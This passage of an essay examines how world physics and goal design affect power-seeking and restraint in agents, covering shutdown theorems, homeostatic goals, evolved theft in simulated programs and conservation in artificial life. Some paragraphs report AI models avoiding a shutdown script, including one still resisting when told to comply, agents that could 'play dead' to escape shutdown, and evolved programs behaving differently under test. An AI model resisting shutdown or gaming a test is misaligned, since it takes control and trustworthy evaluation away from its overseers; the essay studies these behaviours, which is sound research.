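None of this shows what goals a trained agent will have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the theorem to account for training. They start from the fact that several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end led to the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

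Krakovna and Kramar define the *training-compatible goal set* as the set of reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these functions at random, with equal probability. The agent then enters a new state where it can shut down or carry on. It can't get from there to any state it saw in training, so training gives no information about the rewards of the states it can reach.

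Suppose shutdown is best under some goal compatible with the training. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting produces a new goal that fits the training just as well. Under this new goal, carrying on is better because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly, whereas it receives the reward for shutdown only once. If there are *n* such states, carrying on is better under at least *n* compatible goals for every one under which shutdown is best. With nine states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least 90 per cent of compatible goals.

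The world's physics affects *n*. A state counts toward *n* only if the agent's visits to it, discounted by how late they come, add up to more than 1. Suppose the state is eating from a berry patch that the agent first reaches on its tenth step. If the agent can then eat on every step, the total at γ = 0.9 is about 3.9, and the state counts. If the berries take ten steps to regrow, the total is about 0.6, and it doesn't. At γ = 0.99, the total for the slow patch is about 9.6, so the state counts. Slow regrowth can therefore weaken the argument when the agent is impatient, but not when it is patient.

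*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues against the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who finds a pet albino snake unattended for the first time will probably walk away, and having the option to steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children makes little difference. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, an agent that had never met an albino snake would walk away at most half the time, and less often with each further option. But trained models learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases. Thorstad accepts that training may contain too few shutdown requests and that adding more could help, but this is a different concern from the one in the theorem.

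CoinRun supports part of this criticism. The agent learned to reach the end of the level, a simple goal closely linked to the reward, rather than an arbitrary goal from the compatible set. The result gives less support to Thorstad's larger point, because the simple goal was still the wrong one. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw as an assumption that later work should relax. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats power-seeking as established in some formal settings, also grants that Krakovna and Kramar's proof replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with another idealisation.

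Thorstad also reviews an experiment that changed the instructions but kept the task the same. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later tested three leading models and found that explaining how to comply removed the resistance. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on how the models interpreted their task. Grok 4's result is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, though Thorstad regards it as a problem with one model.

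### Goals that can be satisfied

A designer can also limit how much an agent has reason to take by giving it a goal it can complete. Suppose an agent gathers units of food, each of which spoils with probability 0.1 before the agent is scored. The table compares three such agents that differ only in their goals. The first scores 1 for every unit left. The second scores 1 if at least ten are left and 0 otherwise. The third has a *set point* of ten and loses a point for every unit above or below it.

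| Units gathered | As many as possible | At least ten | Exactly ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.35 | −1.00 |
| 11 | 9.9 | 0.70 | −0.73 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 0.89 | −1.08 |
| 13 | 11.7 | 0.97 | −1.78 |
| 14 | 12.6 | 0.99 | −2.62 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 1.00 | −8.00 |

The first agent gains 0.9 from every further unit, so it never has a reason to stop. The second gains 0.35 from the eleventh unit but only about 0.02 from the fourteenth, so even a small penalty for gathering will stop it. The third does best with eleven and would refuse a twelfth. Spoilage raises the amount the second and third agents gather, since they would need only ten units without it, but the first would take everything either way.

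The structural side has two answers. If gathering carries no penalty, the second agent still gains slightly from each extra unit, much like Bostrom's agent recounting its 32 paperclips. A set point removes that incentive, but an agent that must stay near its set point forever still needs to survive and secure a supply, so it may guard a food source it has no reason to empty.

*Homeostasis* is the regulation of a quantity around a set point, as with body temperature. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested whether learning algorithms can acquire such a goal. The agents moved around a five-by-five grid. In one version, food was always good. In another, the score also included penalties for eating too little or too much. Agents trained with a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored about 19.9 in the first version, as well as hand-written rules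 did. In the second they scored about −91, roughly the same as an agent moving at random, while the hand-written rules scored 8.2. The limited goal was therefore achievable, but the agents didn't learn it in a million steps of training. The scores combine the two penalties, so we can't tell from them whether the agents starved or overate.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave similar tasks, in text with no map, to two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. The model chose how much to consume at each step, and its level also changed at random by between −5 and +3. It earned one point per unit consumed, but whenever its level was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. At ten units above the target, one more unit would earn 1 point and lose 110. Both models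 mostly kept to the target.

The models did worse when they had two independent levels to manage. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels for several steps and then began to consume more and more of one. By step 99 it was taking 325 units at a time and was almost 11,000 above the target. That step earned 325 points for consumption and a penalty of nearly 110,000. The agent was hoarding, although neither the world nor the score rewarded hoarding. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying patterns in their own earlier actions or falling back on a habit of maximising. They report no failure rates, and some runs went well throughout, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

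In their renewable-resource task, the two models made opposite errors under the same physics. The stock was capped at 20 units and regrew faster when more was left. Under the regrowth formula, an agent could take 5 units per step indefinitely, but only 1 per step after stripping the stock. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini took too little. It let the stock fill up and then, in one run, cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock stayed at its maximum.

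### When only the physics changes

In another version of Pihlakas's grid, food is again the only thing that counts, but it has to regrow, more slowly as it runs low and not at all once it is gone. The deep Q-network agents scored between 1 and 2, while the random agent scored 9. Pihlakas explains that the random agent took a while to find the food, which gave the food time to spread across the map. The new rule made restraint valuable, but the trained agents didn't learn it, so a theory of optimal behaviour would have wrongly predicted how the rule changed their behaviour.

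A rule can also change behaviour as intended. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), copies of GPT-4.1 Mini requested shares of a common resource, with the group's total welfare as their stated objective. A measure of how much they requested beyond their needs averaged 0.64 with no cap and 0.07 with a visible cap. It fell to zero when the researchers added a norm of requesting only what was needed. These comparisons were an afterthought to the main experiment, but they suggest that the cap and the norm each had an effect.

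Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown will still shut down after its world changes slightly. They prove that for near-optimal agents, a small enough change delays shutdown by at most about one step on average, unless it creates a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that the agent can leave. An agent could "play dead" there and never shut down, however small the change was. For a language model with fixed behaviour, they prove a limit on how fast the chance of shutdown can fall as the model's inputs change. That limit doesn't depend on any reward, so a new physical rule matters only by changing what the model reads and what its actions lead to.

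The two views differ most clearly over an agent that meets a new opportunity after training. Suppose agents learn in a version of the Bit Universe where energy can't leave its region, and they never burn the neglected region. The designer then lets energy move between regions. On the structural view, a capable agent with a use for more energy will start burning the neglected region. On Thorstad's view, it depends on why the agent had left the region alone. An agent that merely had no use for the energy will start burning it too, but one that had learned to value what was there may not, even though both would have behaved the same way before the change.

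## The view that a limited energy budget can favour restraint

A third view is that the physics of a world can make stealing harmful to the thief, so that restraint spreads even among agents with no goal that discourages theft. This could happen where acting, stealing and reproducing all draw on one store of energy and theft wastes some of the energy taken. The argument doesn't require agents to have any foresight, whereas Hall's case for trade required them to foresee the benefits of cooperation. Its main evidence comes from programs only 32 bytes long.

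### A world that charges for every instruction

Jha and colleagues start with 16,384 programs made of random bytes, which a simulated Z80 processor runs as machine code. The world has no built-in way to copy a program. *Computational Life* (2024) had shown that copying can still arise, because a program that happens to write its own code over others becomes more common.

In each round, called an epoch, every program has a small chance of a random change to one byte, then receives its 24 units of energy. Running an instruction uses 1 unit. The simulator pairs the programs and joins each pair's code into a 64-byte loop of memory, where both can read and write anywhere. A program with 60 per cent of the pair's energy has a 60 per cent chance of running the next instruction, so programs with more energy also run faster. At the end of the epoch, the simulator splits the memory back into two halves.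 If one program has written itself over the other, there are now two copies of it, and the new copy keeps the overwritten program's remaining energy.

The lossy theft instruction, STEAL, takes 16 units from the partner and adds 12.8 to the thief's store. Theft also lets the thief run more often. If both programs have 24 units, each is equally likely to run next. After one theft, which uses 1 unit to execute, the thief has 35.8 units and its partner has 8. The thief then has an 82 per cent chance of running the next instruction.

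### Stealing as a prisoner's dilemma

The shortest self-copying program that Jha and colleagues could write by hand is 11 bytes long, so they set the energy needed for copying at 11 units. The table shows how much energy a program gains or loses in one epoch if a thief steals once.

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

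With no theft, each program receives 24 units, spends 11 and keeps 13. If one steals from another, the victim loses 16 and ends with a deficit of 3, while the thief adds 12.8 to its 13. If both steal, each gains 12.8 and loses 16.

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect. Stealing gains a player 12.8 units whether or not its partner steals, yet two thieves end up with 9.8 each instead of the 13 they would have if neither stole. In standard models of evolution where individuals meet at random and remember nothing, defectors take over such a population. But when Jha and colleagues ran their world with random pairing for 6 million epochs at a time, stealing stayed rare, both when they fixed the size of a theft and when they let programs set it.

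The table doesn't explain this result, because two programs that steal once each still gain energy every epoch, only more slowly than two that don't steal. They lose energy if they steal repeatedly. Each time both programs steal from each other, each ends up 4.2 units worse off, including the unit it uses to run the STEAL instruction, so a pair that steals four times each ends the epoch with less energy than it had at the start.

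### Why stealing didn't take over

One explanation in the paper is starvation. If a thief steals δ units with every byte it writes, keeps a fraction α of them, and needs *L* writes to copy itself, Jha and colleagues calculate that a pair with an income of ε each runs out of energy before the copy is finished when

2ε < *L*(1 + (1 − α)δ)

With ε = 24, *L* = 11 and α = 0.8, the limit is a theft of about 16.8 units. An experiment by Jha and colleagues seems to fit this. They turned mutation off and seeded a random population with 1 per cent working copiers and 1 per cent STEAL instructions. Thieves remained a minority throughout, and stealing fell sharply when the size of a theft rose from 16 units to 32.

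However, the formula overstates the danger because it counts destroyed energy against the thief on every write, even after the partner has nothing left. Eleven thefts of 16.8 units would take 185 units from a partner that has 24. Since a store can't fall below zero, emptying this partner destroys at most a fifth of 24, or 4.8 units. The thief would then hold 43.2 units, minus a little for the STEAL instructions, which is more than enough for 11 writes. Starvation is a real risk only when two programs keep stealing from each other.

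In the paper's mathematical model, theft also slows the pair down, but this seems to explain little of why thieves stayed in the minority. Each step takes longer when the pair has less energy, and a longer epoch brings a higher risk of harmful mutation. At the mutation rate in the main runs, two non-stealers have a 99.5 per cent chance of escaping mutation in the model, and taking twice as long would reduce this only to about 99.1 per cent. Thieves also stayed in the minority with mutation turned off.

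Saved energy seems to matter more. A non-stealer that keeps meeting other non-stealers can go from 24 units to a full store of 255 in 18 epochs. If it then meets a thief with 24 units, it runs about 91 per cent of the instructions, and the thief runs roughly one before the non-stealer has made its 11 writes. By the paper's approximation, a non-stealer that starts with about 105 units will still have more energy than such a thief when its copy is complete. But thieves can save too, and Jha and colleagues offer this part of their theory as a conjecture.

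To isolate the cause, they built a simpler model in which each of 1,000 agents either always cooperates or always defects. One agent in each pair copies the other's strategy, and the agent with more energy is more likely to be copied. When two cooperators meet, each gains 2 units of energy, and when two defectors meet, each loses 0.5. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. If both start with 10 units, the defector ends with 13.5 and the cooperator with 8. The defector is copied 63 per cent of the time if copying depends on energy after the meeting, and half the time if it depends on energy before the meeting. Defectors took over under the first rule and cooperators under the second, although the payoffs were identical. Cooperators also took over when copying came before the meeting.

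Jha and colleagues then let agents inherit a timing rule along with a strategy. Cooperators took over when two defectors lost energy or broke even, and kept a substantial share of the population even when two defectors gained 1 unit each. The outcome therefore depends partly on the order of events. A world in which theft destroys energy can still favour thieves if they can use the energy they steal to reproduce before anything else happens.

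### Changing the size and efficiency of theft

Jha and colleagues tested lossy transfer directly in a further set of runs. They shortened STEAL to a single byte so that it could evolve more easily, and tried six sizes of theft with four levels of efficiency, ten times each. The table averages over the levels of efficiency.

| Units per theft | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
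| Programs that steal (%) | 11 | 17 | 31 | 8 | 23 | 30 |

Starvation might explain the drop between 16 and 24 units, but it doesn't seem to explain the recovery at 32 and 64. Efficiency made almost no difference to how common thieves were. They made up 21 per cent of programs when they kept a quarter of what they took, and 20 per cent when they kept 95 per cent. If starvation were holding them back, these figures should be far apart, because by the formula thieves that keep a quarter starve at every size in the table except 4, while those that keep 95 per cent starve at none. The amount a thief actually gained per theft was only weakly correlated with the number of thieves (0.14).

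Jha and colleagues left out lossless theft because it only moves energy between agents, which removes the dilemma. They expect pure competition in such a world. Two agents that stole from each other would each end up with 13 units, the same as if neither had stolen. The study's results suggest that raising the share of stolen energy a thief keeps from 95 to 100 per cent might not matter much, but that case would have to be simulated to find out.

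### Changing who meets whom and where energy comes from

Stealing was rare whether programs met random partners or only their neighbours on a grid. Pairing neighbours mainly led to more complex programs that were more similar to each other. The choice of pairing mattered much more when some places on the grid received more energy than others. Under random pairing, the population then declined into simple programs with little energy, whereas under local pairing, efficient copiers evolved in the rich areas and spread into the poor ones. Because these comparisons measured energy and complexity, they show that local contact helps a population cope with an uneven energy supply, but they don't show that it prevents theft.

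In another version, programs had to earn most of their energy by doing sums. They received free energy only when their stores fell below a set level. When Jha and colleagues raised that level, free energy became easier to get and the programs solved fewer sums. Each program could solve its own sum, by adding a constant to its input, or a joint sum, by adding its partner's input to its own. The joint sum took more instructions. If both programs solved the joint sum, they earned 144 units each, and if both solved their own, they earned 120 each. If one solved its own sum while its partner solved the joint one, it earned 168 and its partner earned 48.

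This is also a prisoner's dilemma, and the programs again mostly cooperated. Stealing rose for a while as the programs evolved the longer code for the joint sum, then fell. The limit on storage may have helped, because a program that already holds 111 units fills its store with the 144 from the joint sum and has no room for the extra 24 it could get by defecting.

Jha and colleagues didn't report how stealing changed with the basic energy supply. They tried incomes from 12 to 64 units in early runs and chose 24, because the programs starved on much less and didn't need each other on much more. Two mathematical models of theft between randomly paired individuals partly address this question. In *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (Requejo and Camacho, 2011), a thief spends a fixed amount of energy to steal up to a fixed maximum. As thieves multiply, their victims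 have less to steal, until the average theft yields barely more energy than it uses. When a theft used 660 units and could yield up to 970, thieves and non-thieves coexisted, but when the maximum was 670, the non-thieves took over. Halving the energy supply would halve the population without changing the proportion of thieves.

The energy supply does matter in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013), where something other than energy, such as space, fixes the population size. Each individual holds one unit of energy or none, and thieves need a unit to attack. If an attack uses up the thief's unit half the time, non-thieves survive only when each thief can attack more than about 7.6 times for every unit of income. When energy is more plentiful than that, everyone ends up a thief. Scarcity helps non-thieves because it leaves most thieves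 without the energy to attack. But the threshold rises steeply as attacks use up the unit less often. If an attack uses it up one time in ten, energy must be more than a hundred times scarcer than in the first case for non-thieves to survive.

### What the "cooperators" do to their partners

Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it doesn't steal while copying itself. They point out that such a program still does harm, since it reproduces by overwriting its partner. One of their published traces follows a non-stealer with 200 units and a thief with 157. The thief steals twice. Between the thefts, the non-stealer overwrites the first two bytes of the thief's code, where the stealing loop begins. When the loop returns to the start, the damaged code sends the thief to an instruction that halts it. The non-stealer then copies all 32 of its bytes over the thief.

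By that point the winner has about 127 units and the overwritten half has 177, including what the thief stole. Two copies of the winner now hold all of this energy. A program that is about to overwrite its partner gains little by stealing from it first, because the energy would come from its own future copy and a fifth of it would be lost. So some of the restraint in this world may come from the rule that copies inherit their victims' energy. If overwriting a program wiped out its store, stealing first would save 80 per cent of it, and thieves might do much better. Jha and colleagues do not report testing this.

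The trace also shows that copying can take more energy than the payoff table assumes. Writing 32 bytes takes 32 units, which is more than the program receives in an epoch, so it could copy itself only because it had stored energy.

Programs also found ways to use their partners' energy without stealing. In one set of runs, Jha and colleagues disabled STEAL and took the energy for each instruction from the half of memory it used, whichever program was running it. Some programs evolved to jump into their partner's half and do their copying from there, which used the partner's energy. This happened almost only with local pairing, and Jha and colleagues describe it as mutual dependence. Still, it is hard to call these programs restrained, because they had only switched to another way of using their partners' energy.

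None of these programs plans ahead or represents its partner. Their habits fit the exact penalties under which they evolved, as a related experiment without theft illustrates. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested similar programs on a sum before letting them meet. Programs that passed got more chances to meet others and copy themselves, but this advantage shrank with every step they used in the test. Programs evolved to tell the test from a real meeting, and they ran less of their code only during the test, where extra steps were penalised.

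### Exploiting a partner without ruining it

A more capable thief could take less from each victim and steal from it again later. In the payoff table, a non-stealer has 13 units left over each epoch. A thief that took exactly those 13 would gain 10.4 units each time, and the victim could still cover its own energy use. With random pairing, though, a program has only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of meeting the same partner in the next epoch, so any energy it leaves behind will almost certainly benefit other programs instead.

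Stealing did spread in a version where programs with more than 128 units received no free energy. In this version, the richer program always ran first, and programs could also give energy away without loss. When thefts were fixed at 16 units and each program's instructions used its own energy, a large part of the population stole, and average energy rose. This is probably because robbing a program with 140 units brings it down to 124, so it qualifies for another 24. The theft destroys only 3.2 units, so the pair gains energy overall. Stealing didn't become established when chance decided which program ran first, so thieves also needed the priority that extra energy gave them.

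Parasites show how exploitation evolves when the exploiter depends on its victim. A parasite's success depends on how fast it spreads and how long each infection lasts. Multiplying faster helps it spread but may kill the host sooner. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) reviews models in which selection favours the level of harm that best balances these effects. If spread rises with the square root of the death rate that the parasite adds, for example, the best added death rate equals the rate at which infections would end anyway. The parasite is then moderate, but it still exploits its host. Few studies have measured this trade-off directly, but experiments show that parasites become milder when they pass mainly from parent to offspring, and so depend on the host's survival.

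Learning agents can exploit a partner without harming the source of their payoffs. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, which used a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. They trained an agent against many fixed strategies, so that it learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, behaving so that its partner did best by cooperating while it took the larger share. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) had reported the same against partners that learned between games. The payoffs in these games never run down, so the agent's behaviour does not depend on a shared energy budget.

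When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters together, each restrained the other and pushed it towards cooperation. Two extorters can't both succeed, because their demands conflict. If each ensures that its gain over mutual defection is always three times its partner's, for example, then each gain has to be three times the other, which is possible only if both are zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) concludes that extortion therefore doesn't last in an evolving population, unless extorters can recognise one another and treat their own kind differently.

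This protection is weaker when the stronger and weaker sides are separate groups. As extortion spreads within a single population, extorters meet each other more often and lose their advantage. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from different populations, and a host species could use it to enslave the organisms living inside it.

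## Does conservation matter apart from scarcity? Evidence from artificial life

In Jha and colleagues' simulated world, programs rarely stole even though energy was scarce. But energy there wasn't conserved, because the simulator created it each round and running instructions destroyed it. People who expect agents to fight over resources often have conserved matter in mind. An agent that needs ten units and can find only five is equally short whether or not the resource is conserved, but conservation also affects where it can get the other five. Some artificial life researchers think this changes what evolves.

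### Conserved but plentiful, scarce but free

*Conservation is not an ecology* describes how the developer of Substrate, a project in which small programs transform resources, reproduce and compete, accidentally separated conservation from scarcity. The software created a fresh packet of resources inside each organism's own cycle. Every packet was conserved from its creation to its use, so the accounts balanced exactly, but no organism could go short because of another. In the corrected version, five packets per time step arrived in a store that all the organisms shared. The accounts still balanced, but the organisms now competed for packets. Over 20 steps, they took 91 packets and found nothing 14 times.

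The table sets out what each combination of rules should do to agents that need material to survive or reproduce.

| | Enough for everyone | Too little for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Material comes from nothing | No reason to collect it or to compete | A reason to reach the supply first, but a rival's body is worthless as material |
| Material is conserved | A reason to collect it, but not to take it from others | A reason to reach the supply first, and rivals' bodies are part of the supply |

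Conservation and scarcity are hard to separate when agents are made of the conserved material and can multiply, because population growth makes the material scarce without any change in the rules. Suppose a closed world contains 100 units of matter and a body takes 10. The first organism has 90 free units around it and nothing to gain from attacking others. Once there are ten organisms, no free matter remains, and none of them can build another body without taking apart an existing one.

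A designer could instead create matter freely and cap the population at ten. An eleventh organism could again be born only after another died, but a killer would gain only a vacancy, which any other organism might fill first. In the closed world, a killer would gain its victim's 10 units of matter. So conservation should strengthen selection for predation even when both worlds are equally crowded.

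Taking more resources helps an organism only if it can use them. In an early version of Substrate, copying a program of eleven instructions took 26 time steps, so a rich organism couldn't reproduce much sooner than a poor one, and its surplus was useless. The developer later added an instruction that copies a whole block in one step, so organisms could turn extra resources into extra offspring. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem has a similar condition, that an agent takes resources only if it can use the surplus.

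### How Tierra and Avida ration time and space

Tierra starts with a block of blank computer memory and one self-copying program, which its creator, Thomas Ray, wrote by hand. The program copies itself one instruction at a time. When copies fill the memory, the operating system deletes older programs to make room for new ones. Random copying errors produce variants, and those that copy themselves faster become more common.

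Copying a program in Tierra creates new instructions from nothing, but the total memory that holds them is fixed, so in one sense Tierra conserves memory. But only the operating system frees memory, so a program cannot kill a neighbour to make room and does not need to.

Programs in Tierra still evolved to exploit each other. Short parasites appeared that could reproduce only with the help of a longer host. Some hosts became resistant, and hyperparasites evolved that used parasites to reproduce. *Ecological Evolution* (Ray, 1996) identifies two resources that programs possess and others evolve to exploit, processor time and the information in their code. A parasite that uses its host's copying code leaves that code intact, but a processor step spent copying one program can't also copy another. Exploitation can therefore evolve without conserved matter, as long as one program has something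 another can use.

Tierra's particular design might have made parasites more likely. Hickinbotham and Stepney (2015), in *Environmental bias forces parasitism in Tierra*, identified four sources of bias in how its programs evolve. When they removed three of these biases, parasitism and the other known innovations still appeared, as they did in the original system. Tierra's parasites therefore don't depend on those three biases, but they might depend on the fourth, or on something common to many worlds of self-copiers. Other evidence fits the second explanation. According to Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, parasites emerge readily in models and laboratory experiments on the RNA world, a proposed early stage of life in which RNA molecules copied each other. These parasites would drive the populations extinct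 if compartments or spatial patterns didn't contain them.

In Avida, programs can also reproduce faster by solving computational problems that the experimenter has chosen. In one study of how complex features evolve, the experimenters rewarded nine problems of increasing difficulty. A program can solve these without taking anything from a neighbour, although its offspring still compete for space. Taylor points out that the pressure towards complexity in that study came from the list of rewards. Any pressure to earn rewards came from the same list, so Avida programs that earn more rewards over time are poor evidence about instrumental goals.

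### Would recycling matter make agents take more?

Every run of Tierra eventually produced only variations that had no effect on survival. Taylor thinks free matter is probably a significant part of why such worlds stop producing anything new. According to *Exploring the concept of openended evolution*, a world without conservation doesn't need food webs because its resources don't need recycling. Where organisms consist of elements that are conserved, each species creates openings for others that eat it or break down its waste, and the loss of one species can affect many more.

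Conserved matter might favour better weapons, as Taylor expects, but taking from others can be self-defeating for an organism that depends on them. Suppose a closed world has 100 units of plant matter. Grazers turn 5 units into waste each step, and decomposers turn the waste back into plants at the same rate. If the grazers wipe out the decomposers, the plants run out after 20 steps. An agent that planned ahead would protect the decomposers, but evolution wouldn't necessarily produce grazers that did. Until the plants ran out, a grazer that also ate decomposers would have more food than one that didn't, so its descendants would spread.

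A world with conservation rules could favour more predation, more restraint, or a collapse that ends both. Taylor is making an argument about design, not reporting a measurement, and says the exact evolutionary consequences of such rules still have to be worked out.

### Conserved instruction codes in Stringmol

Hickinbotham and Stepney (2015), in *Conservation of Matter Increases Evolutionary Activity*, tested the idea in Stringmol, an *artificial chemistry*, which is a simulated world of molecules that react by invented rules. Each molecule is a string of instruction codes drawn from a set of 33, and two molecules react by running the program in one of the strings. Under conservation, the codes are the matter of this world, so building a molecule takes codes from a limited stock.

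In the first of their three experiments, they varied the number of codes and found a concentration at which evolution was most active. In the second, they searched for the best mixture, allowing some codes to be rarer than others. Activity increased, but separate searches ended with different mixtures, so no single mixture was responsible. In the third, they supplied more of the codes that had been rare in the high-activity mixtures, and activity fell.

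*Evolutionary activity* here has a precise meaning, which Hickinbotham, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Maximizing the Adjacent Possible in Automata Chemistries*, set out. If *p*(*i*, *t*) is the share of the population that belongs to type *i* at step *t*, the activity of a run is

A = Σ ( *p*(*i*, *t*) − *p*(*i*, *t* − 1) )²

The sum covers all types and steps but includes only increases. A type that jumps from 10 to 40 per cent in one step adds 0.3², or 0.09. If it makes the same climb in three equal steps, it adds only 0.03. Squaring is meant to distinguish types with a real advantage, which should spread fast, from those that drift upwards by chance.

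Hickinbotham and Stepney conclude that conservation supplies an important evolutionary pressure. But all three experiments changed how much of each code was available, and therefore how scarce it was. In the third, activity fell because the supply of certain codes rose, and conserving those codes didn't prevent the fall. The results fit the view that conservation matters because it makes particular materials run short. A test for a separate effect of conservation should compare this world with one where the same codes were just as hard to get but were created from nothing, so that a molecule's neighbours were no use as a source.

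The measure also doesn't show why a type spread. A molecule that copied itself more accurately and one that destroyed its rivals would add the same amount to the measure if their shares of the population grew at the same speed. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues report in *Open-Ended Evolution* that the measure uses only population data, and that Hickinbotham himself asked whether such measures reduce a complex system too far.

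### Moving mass between cells

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells, each of which updates its state based on the cells around it. In Lenia, a cell can take any value from 0 to 1, and some rules produce moving blobs that look like microscopic organisms, which researchers call creatures. A growth function raises or lowers each cell's value without keeping the total constant, so Lenia doesn't conserve mass. Under most rules chosen at random, the pattern either dies out or spreads across the whole grid.

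*Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) keeps Lenia's calculation but uses the result to set each place's *affinity*, or how strongly it attracts matter, rather than to add or remove matter. Matter flows towards higher affinity, except in crowded places, where it mostly spreads out. The program moves each cell's contents as a square patch slightly wider than a cell and divides them among the cells the patch lands on. For example, on a single row with the paper's settings, if a cell's 13 units shift right by a fifth of a cell, 9.5 stay and 3.5 move to the next cell.

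*MaCE* (Papadopoulos and Guichard, 2025) conserves mass with a simpler rule. On every step, each cell divides all its mass among itself and its eight neighbours in proportion to e^(βA), where A is the affinity of the receiving cell. At β = 0, all nine cells get equal shares, and as β rises, more of the mass goes to the cell with the highest affinity.

Suppose three cells in a row hold 8, 5 and 4 units of mass, from left to right, and their values of e^(βA) are 1, 3 and 1. The left cell can divide its mass only between itself and the middle cell, so it keeps a quarter and sends three quarters to the middle.

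| | To the left cell | To the middle cell | To the right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left cell (8) | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| From the middle cell (5) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| From the right cell (4) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| New total | 3 | 12 | 2 |

The total is 17 units before and after. Conserving it doesn't require calculating it, because each cell only divides the mass it already has. If β doubles, the three values become 1, 9 and 1, and the left cell sends 90 per cent of its mass to the middle.

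Flow-Lenia and MaCE both make creatures much easier to find. Plantec and colleagues ran the same 105 random sets of rules in Lenia and Flow-Lenia. Lenia mostly produced empty or exploding patterns, while Flow-Lenia mostly produced compact ones. With MaCE, Papadopoulos and Guichard judged by eye that about 83 of 100 random worlds contained moving creatures. A different way of choosing the random rules reduced this to about 61 per cent but gave more variety.

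These effects come from conservation itself, since patterns can stop exploding even when nothing competes or runs short. But they concern whether patterns persist. A compact blob hasn't acquired anything, and it keeps its mass because the update rule doesn't allow mass to vanish.

### Creatures that can grow only at each other's expense

Creatures in Flow-Lenia compete when those with different rules share a grid. Plantec and colleagues attached some of each creature's rules to its matter, so the rules travel with it like genes. When matter from two creatures arrives in the same cell, the program picks one creature's rules at random, favouring the one that brought more mass, and applies them to everything there. If one creature brings 2 units, the other brings 1 and no others contribute, the larger contributor wins about 73 per cent of the time. The winner then has all 3 units. This transfer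 destroys nothing, unlike theft in the world of Jha and colleagues.

In the basic version, 64 creatures start with all the matter there will ever be, so a creature can grow only by converting others. Plantec and colleagues expect this to favour creatures that protect their mass, but they also expect too much defence to be risky, because a creature that never expands could disappear when a random mutation hits it. They saw some species take over others and some form stable structures together without competing. Raising the mutation rate increased the number of species less than proportionally, which they take as a sign of competition.

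Plantec and colleagues then changed the physics in two ways. In the food version, every creature loses mass at a fixed rate and can replace it by converting other creatures or by absorbing food that appears at random places. In the dissipative version, the simulator regularly deletes matter from random patches and adds new random creatures in one corner. They predicted more evolutionary activity in both versions and ran each five times for 500,000 steps.

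| | Basic | Food | Dissipative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Lowest | In between | Highest |
| Activity divided by total mass | Highest on average | Lower, but close to basic by the end | Much lower |
| Diversity of rules | Grew steadily | Rose quickly, then levelled off | Far lower than in the others |

The ranking reverses because Flow-Lenia's measure multiplies squared increases in share by the total mass. A creature whose share grows from 10 to 40 per cent adds 9 points in a world with 100 units of mass and 18 in a world with 200. Only the basic version holds total mass constant, so the raw scores partly reflect how much matter each world contained. Plantec and colleagues acknowledge that, after the correction, the results contradict the prediction that shared food and dissipation make evolution more active.

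The comparison doesn't show that conservation caused the basic version's lead, because the other two versions each changed several rules at once. The food version added upkeep and a source of mass other than rivals. The dissipative version added random destruction and a stream of newcomers. The measure also counts any difference in rules, however small, as a new species.

Papadopoulos and Guichard came closer to separating the rules when they added upkeep and food while keeping total mass constant. Creatures steadily lost mass, which the program returned as food pellets. In one run of about 10,000 steps, the first creatures had a red core and barely moved. As they lost mass, they expelled the core, began to move, and spread across the grid, dividing as they fed. Eating sometimes restored the core and stopped them until they had lost mass again.

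Foraging thus appeared without a reward for food, in a world where the total amount of matter never changed. Upkeep seems to have triggered it, since the creatures began to move as they lost mass. They slowed down when fed, so they were responding to shortage rather than seeking ever more food. They also had no way to pass on a successful form, so each new creature had to go through the same change.

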